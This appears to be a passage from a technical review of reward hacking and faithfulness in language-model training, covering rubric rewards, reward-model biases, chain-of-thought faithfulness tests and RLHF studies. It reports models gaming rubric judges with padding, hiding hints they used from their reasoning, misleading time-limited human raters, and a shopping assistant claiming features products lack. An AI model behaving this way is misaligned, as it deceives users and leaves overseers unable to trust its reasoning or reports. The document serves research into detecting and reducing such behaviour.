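The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer. The share of error-related items that answers met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

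The factual correctness rating could have fallen even if the share of false claims didn't rise, because the judges were told to base it on the number of errors, with five or more earning the lowest mark. A longer answer with the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence items contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). A patient who reads the whole answer still reads more false statements than before.

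The judges also weren't neutral about length, because their instructions were to score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it partly builds in the preference that the comparison found. No people took part in the comparison. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear majority on both kinds of judging.

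*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives more evidence from criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a summed rubric reward, its ordinary HealthBench rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

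However, the effect depended on the task. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. Both almost always preferred the trained model in creative writing, and they preferred it in most comparisons in dialogue. On science questions, one judge chose the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%, so a single judge without a rubric is not a reliable stand-in for the true reward.

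### Biases in learned reward models

Reward models trained on human preferences have no written rubric items to misapply, but they have other biases. A bias toward long answers was one of the first that researchers tried to remove. *ODIN* (2024) notes that a long, well-formatted but less helpful answer can earn high scores from model judges and sometimes from people. Its method trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that doesn't, and discards the length-correlated output before training the policy. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the trained policy. The method requires knowing the unwanted feature in advance, and it doesn't remove other biases.

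Developers of newer reward models have also tried to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. It measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first when the correct answer was concise and then when the same answer was padded. A model without a length bias would do equally well in both cases.

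They also measured how many points of accuracy each model lost on four sets of multiple-choice questions when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The correction in the table is their own.

| Reward model | Concise answer | Padded answer | Padded, after correction | Loss from hedging | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
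| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of the same length, and preferred longer answers. The four newer models had the opposite bias, often choosing a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one. The penalty for hedging matters more for factuality than these length biases. On questions the reward models got wrong, the newer ones usually still preferred a confident answer to a hedged one, so training a policy on them would reward it for sounding certain.

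For the correction, Fein and colleagues collect a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes just before the score) on pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then remove the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

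$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

This removed most of the length bias in four models and nearly all of the hedging penalty, without retraining. It also reduced a preference for answers in certain list positions, though not in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and didn't change with the hedging correction.

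The correction did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. Each reward model also favoured the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the strongest. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to math problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers did not train a policy on the corrected rewards, so how much reward hacking the correction prevents is unknown.

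### Better judges and items for errors

The simplest remedy in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs was replacing the weak judge with the strong one. This cut wrongly credited items to about a seventh and reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model in every run, and the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons in the best run.

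A developer can also add rubric items for errors. The fever example suggests this may do little, because an error item is another term in the sum, and an answer that fails it can make up the points on other items. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared several such rewards, including one with two extra items for factual correctness and necessity. They report that rewards based on rubric coverage lowered the share of error-related items that answers satisfied.

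Their alternative, FORK, treats the rubric score as recall and combines it with a measure of precision. A judge splits the answer into sentences and decides whether each is correct and whether it contributes enough to the rubric. Each rubric item carries one unit of credit, split among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point adds no credit. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and the reward is a weighted harmonic mean of $P$ and the rubric score $R$. Suppose all four sentences of answer A to the fever question pass, but only six of answer B's twelve do. With equal weights, A gets $2 \times 1 \times 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75$ and B gets $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5 = 0.67$, so the shorter, safer answer receives the higher reward.

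Ryu and colleagues found that, on medical questions, a policy trained on coverage alone beat the untrained model in 10.6% of comparisons, while one trained with FORK beat it in 68.0%. On HealthBench, the win rates were 22.1% and 74.1%. FORK kept coverage about the same while making answers up to 2.6 times shorter. The evaluation used Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions, which favour short, accurate answers, but the FORK-trained model also won under other instructions.

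FORK still depends on a judge model to recognize false statements. Omissions in the rubric can also do more harm under FORK than under a plain sum. If the rubric's writer forgot a useful warning, including it in a response earns nothing under a plain sum, but under FORK it may count as unnecessary and lower the reward.

### Grouping items

ProRubric, the method from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts rubric items into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every item in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Requiring every item resembles the minimum rule, under which the math runs often collapsed. ProRubric may have avoided a collapse because it still adds up the rewards for different groups, so a policy can earn some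 reward before it satisfies them all.

With Qwen3-4B, ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but this was still below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original items without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost points. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none, so length was probably not the main cause of the loss.

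### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every trick a policy finds. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that answers research questions by searching the web and citing what it finds, therefore changes its rubrics during training. According to Ryu and colleagues, the new items come from search results and the policy's own answers, and cover both useful content and bad habits. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises items in response to the policy's errors, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimization to rewards that can't distinguish excellent answers from very good ones, so it refines rubrics by comparing strong, varied answers.

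Revising a rubric can fill gaps in it, but if the reward is still a sum, an answer can make up for failing one item by satisfying others. OnlineRubrics, one of the coverage rewards that Ryu and colleagues compared, added items at every training step by comparing the policy's answers with the untrained model's. They count it among the rewards that lowered satisfaction of error-related items. This result is a reason for caution, but it concerns one method and doesn't establish how well DR Tulu's rubrics resist exploitation.

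### Dropping items at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric as written but omit a random share of its items at each training step. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a summary then gets credit for it only when the relevant item is in use. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same items, so their rewards remain comparable.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to questions from other sets. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model. An item counts as overclaimed if only the training judge credited it.

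| Items dropped | Medical, best score | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 | Science, overclaimed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the items dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than training with dropout to the end, but finding the peak requires a trusted judge or a signal like the self-internalization gap.

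Duplicate items weaken the method. If three items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout removes similar items as a group, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. Giving more weight to the items on which responses differed most lowered scores instead. Late in training, the medical score was 27.0, below that of the run without dropout.

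Yang and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that dropout should slow the learning of one-item tricks because it adds the most noise when a response's advantage depends on a single item. It leaves the average training signal for each response unchanged apart from its scale. They trained each version once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. They also always measured quality with rubrics, so the results show less exploitation of the training judge but not whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the answers. Dropping items also can't penalize a false statement that no item covers.

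## Training runs on stated reasoning

Rubrics and claim checkers mostly score a model's final answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, and developers would like to read it to see why a model answered as it did. Training can make the chain of thought less faithful without making the answers worse, so a developer who monitors only the answers won't notice. Researchers have three main ways to test reasoning faithfulness, and each misses something.

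### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds a hint to the question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C, and asks again.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a judge model checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

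Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the models left it out of their reasoning at least 80% of the time in every setting. They nearly always left out hints given as metadata or as black squares marking an option.

They object to calling all of this unfaithful, because any short explanation has to leave things out. To support this, they sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. With the professor's hint and $k = 16$, the chance was close to 90% for a Gemma model but below 50% for the other two models. With the other kinds of hint, extra samples hardly raised the chance.

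The 90% figure offers limited reassurance because a user normally sees only one response. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of sixteen will mention it about 89% of the time. The test also covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant.

### Cutting or replacing the reasoning

Another approach changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

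$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near zero means that the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

A model's answer can depend on its stated reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out the real cause. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to write a one-sided argument for option C, and that argument then determines the answer. Removing the argument changes the answer, so the reasoning passes a test of whether the answer depends on it, but the reader never learns about the professor. Zaman and Srivastava replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, and in many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases. They also found that part of a hint's effect on the answer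 can pass through reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. This is good evidence that such reasoning sometimes affects the answer, but readers still can't learn about the hint from it.

Yu and colleagues add a second measure, sufficiency, which tests whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. They delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model answer twice, once given both the question and the reasoning and once given only the reasoning. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. They call this measure permissive because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

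### Comparing what mattered with what the explanation names

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, add a word or a remark to a question and record whether the addition changed the model's decision and whether the explanation mentions it. The score is the correlation between the two over many questions. If additions changed the decision on 50 of 100 questions, and the model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentions every addition does well on the hint test, but its mentions don't correlate with whether the additions changed its decisions.

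This test counts an addition as having no influence if it made a decision more likely without changing it. It also can't distinguish mentioning a word from explaining its effect. In one example, adding the word "tutorially" to one option made a trained Llama model switch to another option, which was about making sure some directions were accurate. The model's explanation said the speaker would not worry about accuracy, or about organizing the directions in a "tutorially fashion". The explanation got full marks because it contained the word, although it contradicted the model's answer and gave no sign that the word had affected the choice.

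### Rewarding only the final answer

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer exposed in metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1's did 39% of the time.

The Anthropic team then trained a Claude model on difficult math and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. The model soon mentioned hints more often in its reasoning, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the team rewarded wrong answers and included hints that pointed to them. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The reward did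 not discourage them from mentioning it. Developers could make this worse by penalizing reasoning that a monitor flags, since a model can learn to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks and rewarded only the answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. So an outcome reward seems to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer when the task requires reasoning, but otherwise the link may weaken. This might help explain the plateau Anthropic found, because a hint makes reasoning less necessary.

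Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied passage in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. They call a reasoning step "faithful" if the passage supports it, which is source faithfulness applied to the reasoning. An unsupported step can still accurately record how the model reached its answer.

Before GRPO training, a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave supported answers to 67.4% of the questions in NewsQA, a set based on news articles. Only 6.0% of its chains of thought contained no unsupported sentences, or 39.1% when Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer. Training with a reward for correct answers made the model's answers better supported but left fewer of its chains of thought free of unsupported sentences. Nie and colleagues attribute this decline to the training reinforcing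 bad steps whenever the answer happens to be correct.

Their explanation is plausible, since GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one model on one set of questions, and that training run also lowered the F1 score for answers from 34.1 to 28.6, which a reward for correctness shouldn't do. Like the all-or-nothing reward for long answers, the measure also depends on length, because one unsupported sentence fails a whole chain. Reasoning that only became longer would therefore look less faithful.

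Nie and colleagues have better evidence that unsupported steps matter. They collected cases in which the answer was correct but the reasoning contained a false statement, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about that statement. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are biased upward because the researchers kept only the hardest of five candidate questions for each case. Still, the false statements were evidently often misreadings of the passage, not just careless wording.

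### Scoring every step

One response is to reward the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, do this with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). A claim checker compares each reasoning sentence with supplied evidence and scores it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

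FSPO also changes the advantage of individual sentences. It reverses the sign for contradicted sentences in a response with a positive advantage, and for supported sentences in a response with a negative advantage. Training can then reinforce good steps in a failed attempt and avoid reinforcing bad steps in one that succeeded by luck.

FSPO's sign change can give the most credit to supported sentences in the worst response, whether or not they were useful. If seven responses in a group of eight earn the same reward and the eighth earns less, the seven have an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65. After the sign change, supported sentences get +0.38 in the seven better responses and +2.65 in the worst one.

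Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 math problems, then tested it on three sets of questions not used in training. Its share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, a Chinese counterpart. On HaluEval-QA, where the model must pick the factual answer from two options, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also did better on HaluEval-QA than GRPO with the same step scores added to the reward, so changing individual sentences' advantages seems to have helped.

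These benchmarks score final answers, so they provide little evidence about the reasoning. But Li and Ng report that the reasoning scored higher for factuality than it did after ordinary GRPO, and was about as long.

Their broader claim, that training models to reason makes them hallucinate more, needs some caution. DeepSeek-R1 did score lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all three sets. But several of the smaller reasoning models scored between 11% and 25% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that far below chance probably mean many responses lacked an answer in the expected form.

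### FaithRL

Nie and colleagues' own method, FaithRL, gives every token of the reasoning −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 when the checker finds it supported by the passage and −1 otherwise.

In FaithRL training, policies exploited the step reward by writing sentences that were true but added nothing, much like the obvious claims that inflate factuality scores. FaithRL therefore compares each supported sentence with the earlier sentence most similar to it. If the similarity is above 0.9, the sentence's reward falls by 0.2 the first time the policy returns to that earlier sentence, by 0.4 the second time, and so on until it reaches zero. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

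FaithRL also resamples part of a response when the checker finds an unsupported sentence. It cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and has the policy continue from there. The original and new responses are identical up to that point, so any difference in their rewards must come from what follows.

The table gives averages over five sets of questions, one of which also supplied training data. A judge model decided whether the passage supported each answer.

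| Model and training | Supported answers | F1 score for answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before training | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for empty steps | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 81.8% | 69.9 |
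| FSPO | 90.2% | 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

FaithRL did best on both models, but the step rewards seem to have contributed less than the resampling. Without resampling, the DeepSeek model's answers were hardly better supported than before training. FSPO, which also scores steps but doesn't resample, changed almost nothing on Qwen3-1.7B. The penalty for empty steps had a small effect.

The reasoning also improved, according to a judge separate from the training checker. On NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for correct answers and from 40.6% to 13.9% for wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.4% for correct answers and from 19.7% to 11.5% for wrong ones.

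Neither FSPO nor FaithRL tests whether the reasoning steps determined the answer. A policy could choose an answer first, then write well-supported sentences that lead up to it, and still earn the full reward. The reward for citing table cells doesn't test this either.

### Rewarding explanations that name what changed the decision

Cheah and colleagues rewarded something closer to reasoning faithfulness. They added either random words, inserted where the grammar allowed, or remarks such as a friend's or teacher's opinion in favour of a wrong answer. The model gave its answer first and then explained it. The explanation earned 1 if it mentioned an addition that had changed the decision or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the additions had changed the model's decision, so always or never mentioning them would earn only 0.5 on average.

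The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO, updating only the explanation. The table shows the correlation between influence and mention on unseen questions from the two training datasets and on two held-out datasets.

| Model | Addition | Training datasets: before | After | New datasets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
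| Qwen 8B | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 8B | User's remark | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 8B | User's remark | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

If both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.69 means the explanation is right about 85% of the time, and 0.25 means about 62%. The table shows generalization to new datasets only for users' remarks, and strongly only for Qwen, although Cheah and colleagues describe it as consistent. With random words, both models stayed close to zero on new datasets.

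Users' remarks may be easier for a model to report than random words because each remark names a wrong answer. When the model explains its decision, both the remark and the decision are in its context. If they match, the remark probably changed the decision, whereas a random word offers no such clue. A model could therefore learn to mention the remark whenever it has agreed with it, without any insight into its own decision. This would still tell readers that the model had followed a suggestion, which is useful to know.

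Cheah and colleagues also suggest that Llama learned a general rule, because training on random words led it to mention users' remarks, with a correlation of 0.178. But their results table gives that figure for a model trained on remarks and tested on random words. Training on random words raised Llama's correlation on remarks only from 0.038 to 0.057, which is no evidence of a general rule.

They checked whether the models exploited the reward by copying more of the question into their explanations or by shortening them. The models didn't copy more, but their explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the addition. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a word by accident, and they may also be less informative.

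A more basic weakness is that Cheah and colleagues recorded before training which additions changed the policy's decision, and never updated the record. If the decisions changed during training, the reward would have scored explanations against decisions the policy no longer made. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the final evaluation used the old decisions or new ones.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

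Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried a reward for dependence and got no measurable improvement. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13% of the decision points. The reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d),$$

where $d$ is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after cutting the reasoning short, and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong decision earns nothing, so this is a form of gating, and a correct decision earns 1.3 if it depended on the reasoning.

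The problem was the measure of how much decisions depended on the reasoning. On the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Since filler has no relevant content, most of these changes must have come from disrupting the format. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B almost always chooses to speak, and nearly all the changes were toward speaking.

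Mendi and Bent therefore use the difference between the two rates, 12.6 percentage points, to estimate how much the content matters. If half of the real reasoning preserves more decisions than filler does, the model must be using some of the reasoning's content. The reward did not include this correction, so a policy could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content.

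The table shows the corrected measure for three training runs with each reward, and the average for each reward. Runs with the same reward differed only in their random seed. Before training, the measure was 12.6 points.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correct decisions and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

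All six runs ended with lower dependence than the untrained model. Dependence averaged 5.5 points higher with the bonus than without it, but the best and worst runs without the bonus differed by 18 points. Comparing only the second run of each reward would suggest that the bonus raised dependence by 18 points, while comparing only the third would suggest that it lowered dependence by almost 5. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that researchers should treat each training run, not each test question, as one observation. Three runs with each reward are too few to rule out a modest benefit, such as preventing some of the loss that came with rewarding correctness alone.

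Mendi and Bent's explanation of why the reward failed is also less certain than their criticism of its design. They report that dependence on content didn't rise, but they don't report that dependence on format did, so they haven't shown that the policy exploited the flaw. The policy may have learned very little, because in the original setup all eight responses earned the same reward in roughly 15 out of 16 groups, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. They later made the responses more varied and trained for longer, which cut the share of these groups to about 3 in 16. The quality of the decisions still didn't improve, but they don't report whether dependence on the reasoning increased.

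Meanwhile, the explanations looked better after training. The share that gave the right kind of reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error, rose from 37.8% before training to 42.5% with the correctness reward and 47.4% with the bonus. Two human annotators often disagreed about these categories, so the differences are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a developer who read only the reasoning could mistake a better-sounding explanation for a more faithful one.

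### Why the results differ

The successful methods and the unsuccessful one rewarded different properties. FSPO and FaithRL rewarded steps that the evidence supports, which a checker can judge from the text. Cheah and colleagues rewarded naming a known factor, which a program can verify by searching for a word. Mendi and Bent wanted the decision to depend more on the content of the reasoning, which requires changing how the model decides as well as what it writes. This property is probably the hardest of the three to train.

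Cheah and colleagues also balanced their data to remove the obvious shortcuts, and they kept the decision fixed while training the explanation. Sixteen explanations of one decision can easily differ in whether they mention a word, which gives GRPO differences to compare. In *Why2Speak*, however, the eight responses usually all led to the same decision. Its dependence bonus also had no counterpart to the penalty for mentioning an irrelevant word, because the reward never discouraged dependence on empty text.

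The evaluations also differed, since Cheah and colleagues measured success with nearly the same quantity they had rewarded, while Mendi and Bent used a stricter version of theirs. Mendi and Bent's result might have looked more positive if they had counted every changed decision as dependence. Cheah and colleagues' low scores on random words in new datasets suggest that a stricter test would shrink their gains too. Differences between training runs are less likely to explain those gains, because a rise from 0.04 to 0.66 is large and both models improved.

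The closest comparison is with Yu and colleagues, who also rewarded dependence measured by cutting the reasoning short. They report that adding rewards for causal importance and sufficiency raised both, with the same accuracy as training on correct answers alone. The sufficiency reward may explain these gains, since empty text would give an outside model no information. Their tasks may also suit the method better, because a puzzle often needs intermediate results, while the choice to speak or stay silent is a single token and the model is usually nearly certain of it. But the measure of causal importance does not correct for disrupted format, so some of its rise could be the artifact that Mendi and Bent found. Repeating the measurement with filler in place of the missing reasoning would show how much.

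A developer can also leave the reward alone and change how training updates the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests this on arithmetic problems with hints that are correct three quarters of the time, so a model can score about 75% just by following them. Several changes to the gradients and updates made the model's use of hints visible in its reasoning. One of them also gave much higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning when the hint was wrong, so the model had also become less reliant on hints.

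## Human raters and deployed assistants

A policy rewarded for people's approval can earn it by giving better answers, or by making wrong answers harder to recognize. In most of the runs described so far, the reward came from programs, checkers or model judges. Other researchers have based the reward on people's judgments, or on imitations of them, and compared the change in approval with the change in accuracy.

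### Raters with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this with human raters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

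The training rewards imitated human judgment. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on verdicts from people who judged similar arguments with no time limit, and another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

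Researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models using PPO, then had 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judge answers to 250 questions per task. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Rating errors, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
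| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. False approvals are measured only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

By the end of the first run, raters were less accurate than a coin toss. Their error rate rose more than twice as much as their approval did. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, they must also have rejected more of the right answers. So training made wrong answers more persuasive and also made the arguments a poorer guide to which answers were right.

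The trained models' wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they hadn't become careless.

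Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the original paper's training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims.

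Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as the policy's training inputs for the reading task, and the same inputs plus the argument for the task-specific reward model. They don't list the passage for either. If the list is complete, the policy had to invent any quotation it used, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded right. Training would then favour plausible inventions much more strongly than if the reward model could see the source.

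The programming reward was also weaker than those most developers would use. It agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so it approximated a hurried reviewer fairly well. But a reward based on two easy tests does little to train a policy to write programs that pass the other thirty or so.

The critics reran only one experiment, and in the version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they aren't questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The original results are still informative about rewards assigned without a way to check the evidence, but they are much weaker support for the paper's broader claim that standard RLHF makes models more misleading.

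### Promising features a product doesn't have

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that had information about products while the user could see only their prices. They compared models before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction; the trained models came from their earlier work. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters told the user that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

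| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The product information is a supplied source, so the very large increases in the last two rows are losses of faithfulness to it. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

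Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the products or had stopped reporting what it believed. They measured this with a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. For each statement, they put a multiple-choice question to the model and took the probability $p$ it gave to "true" as its belief. They then recorded whether the model claimed the statement was true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$). The index is

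$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the index is about 0.01. If it claims that the first and third are true, the index is 0.86.

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts but was mostly no more confused about them. This conclusion depends on accepting a multiple-choice probability as a measure of the model's beliefs, and the InstructGPT team had seen no way to infer a model's beliefs. The index measures honesty rather than factuality, so a model whose claims match its mistaken beliefs scores close to zero. The index also rises when a model answers yes almost every time, because claims that hardly vary can't correlate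 strongly with beliefs.

A model judge also checked for four misleading habits: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. All four increased by 27% to 58% on the shopping task, but by only 4% to 10% on two broader sets of prompts. These counts are weaker evidence than the false product claims, because human annotators agreed only slightly on what counted as each habit.

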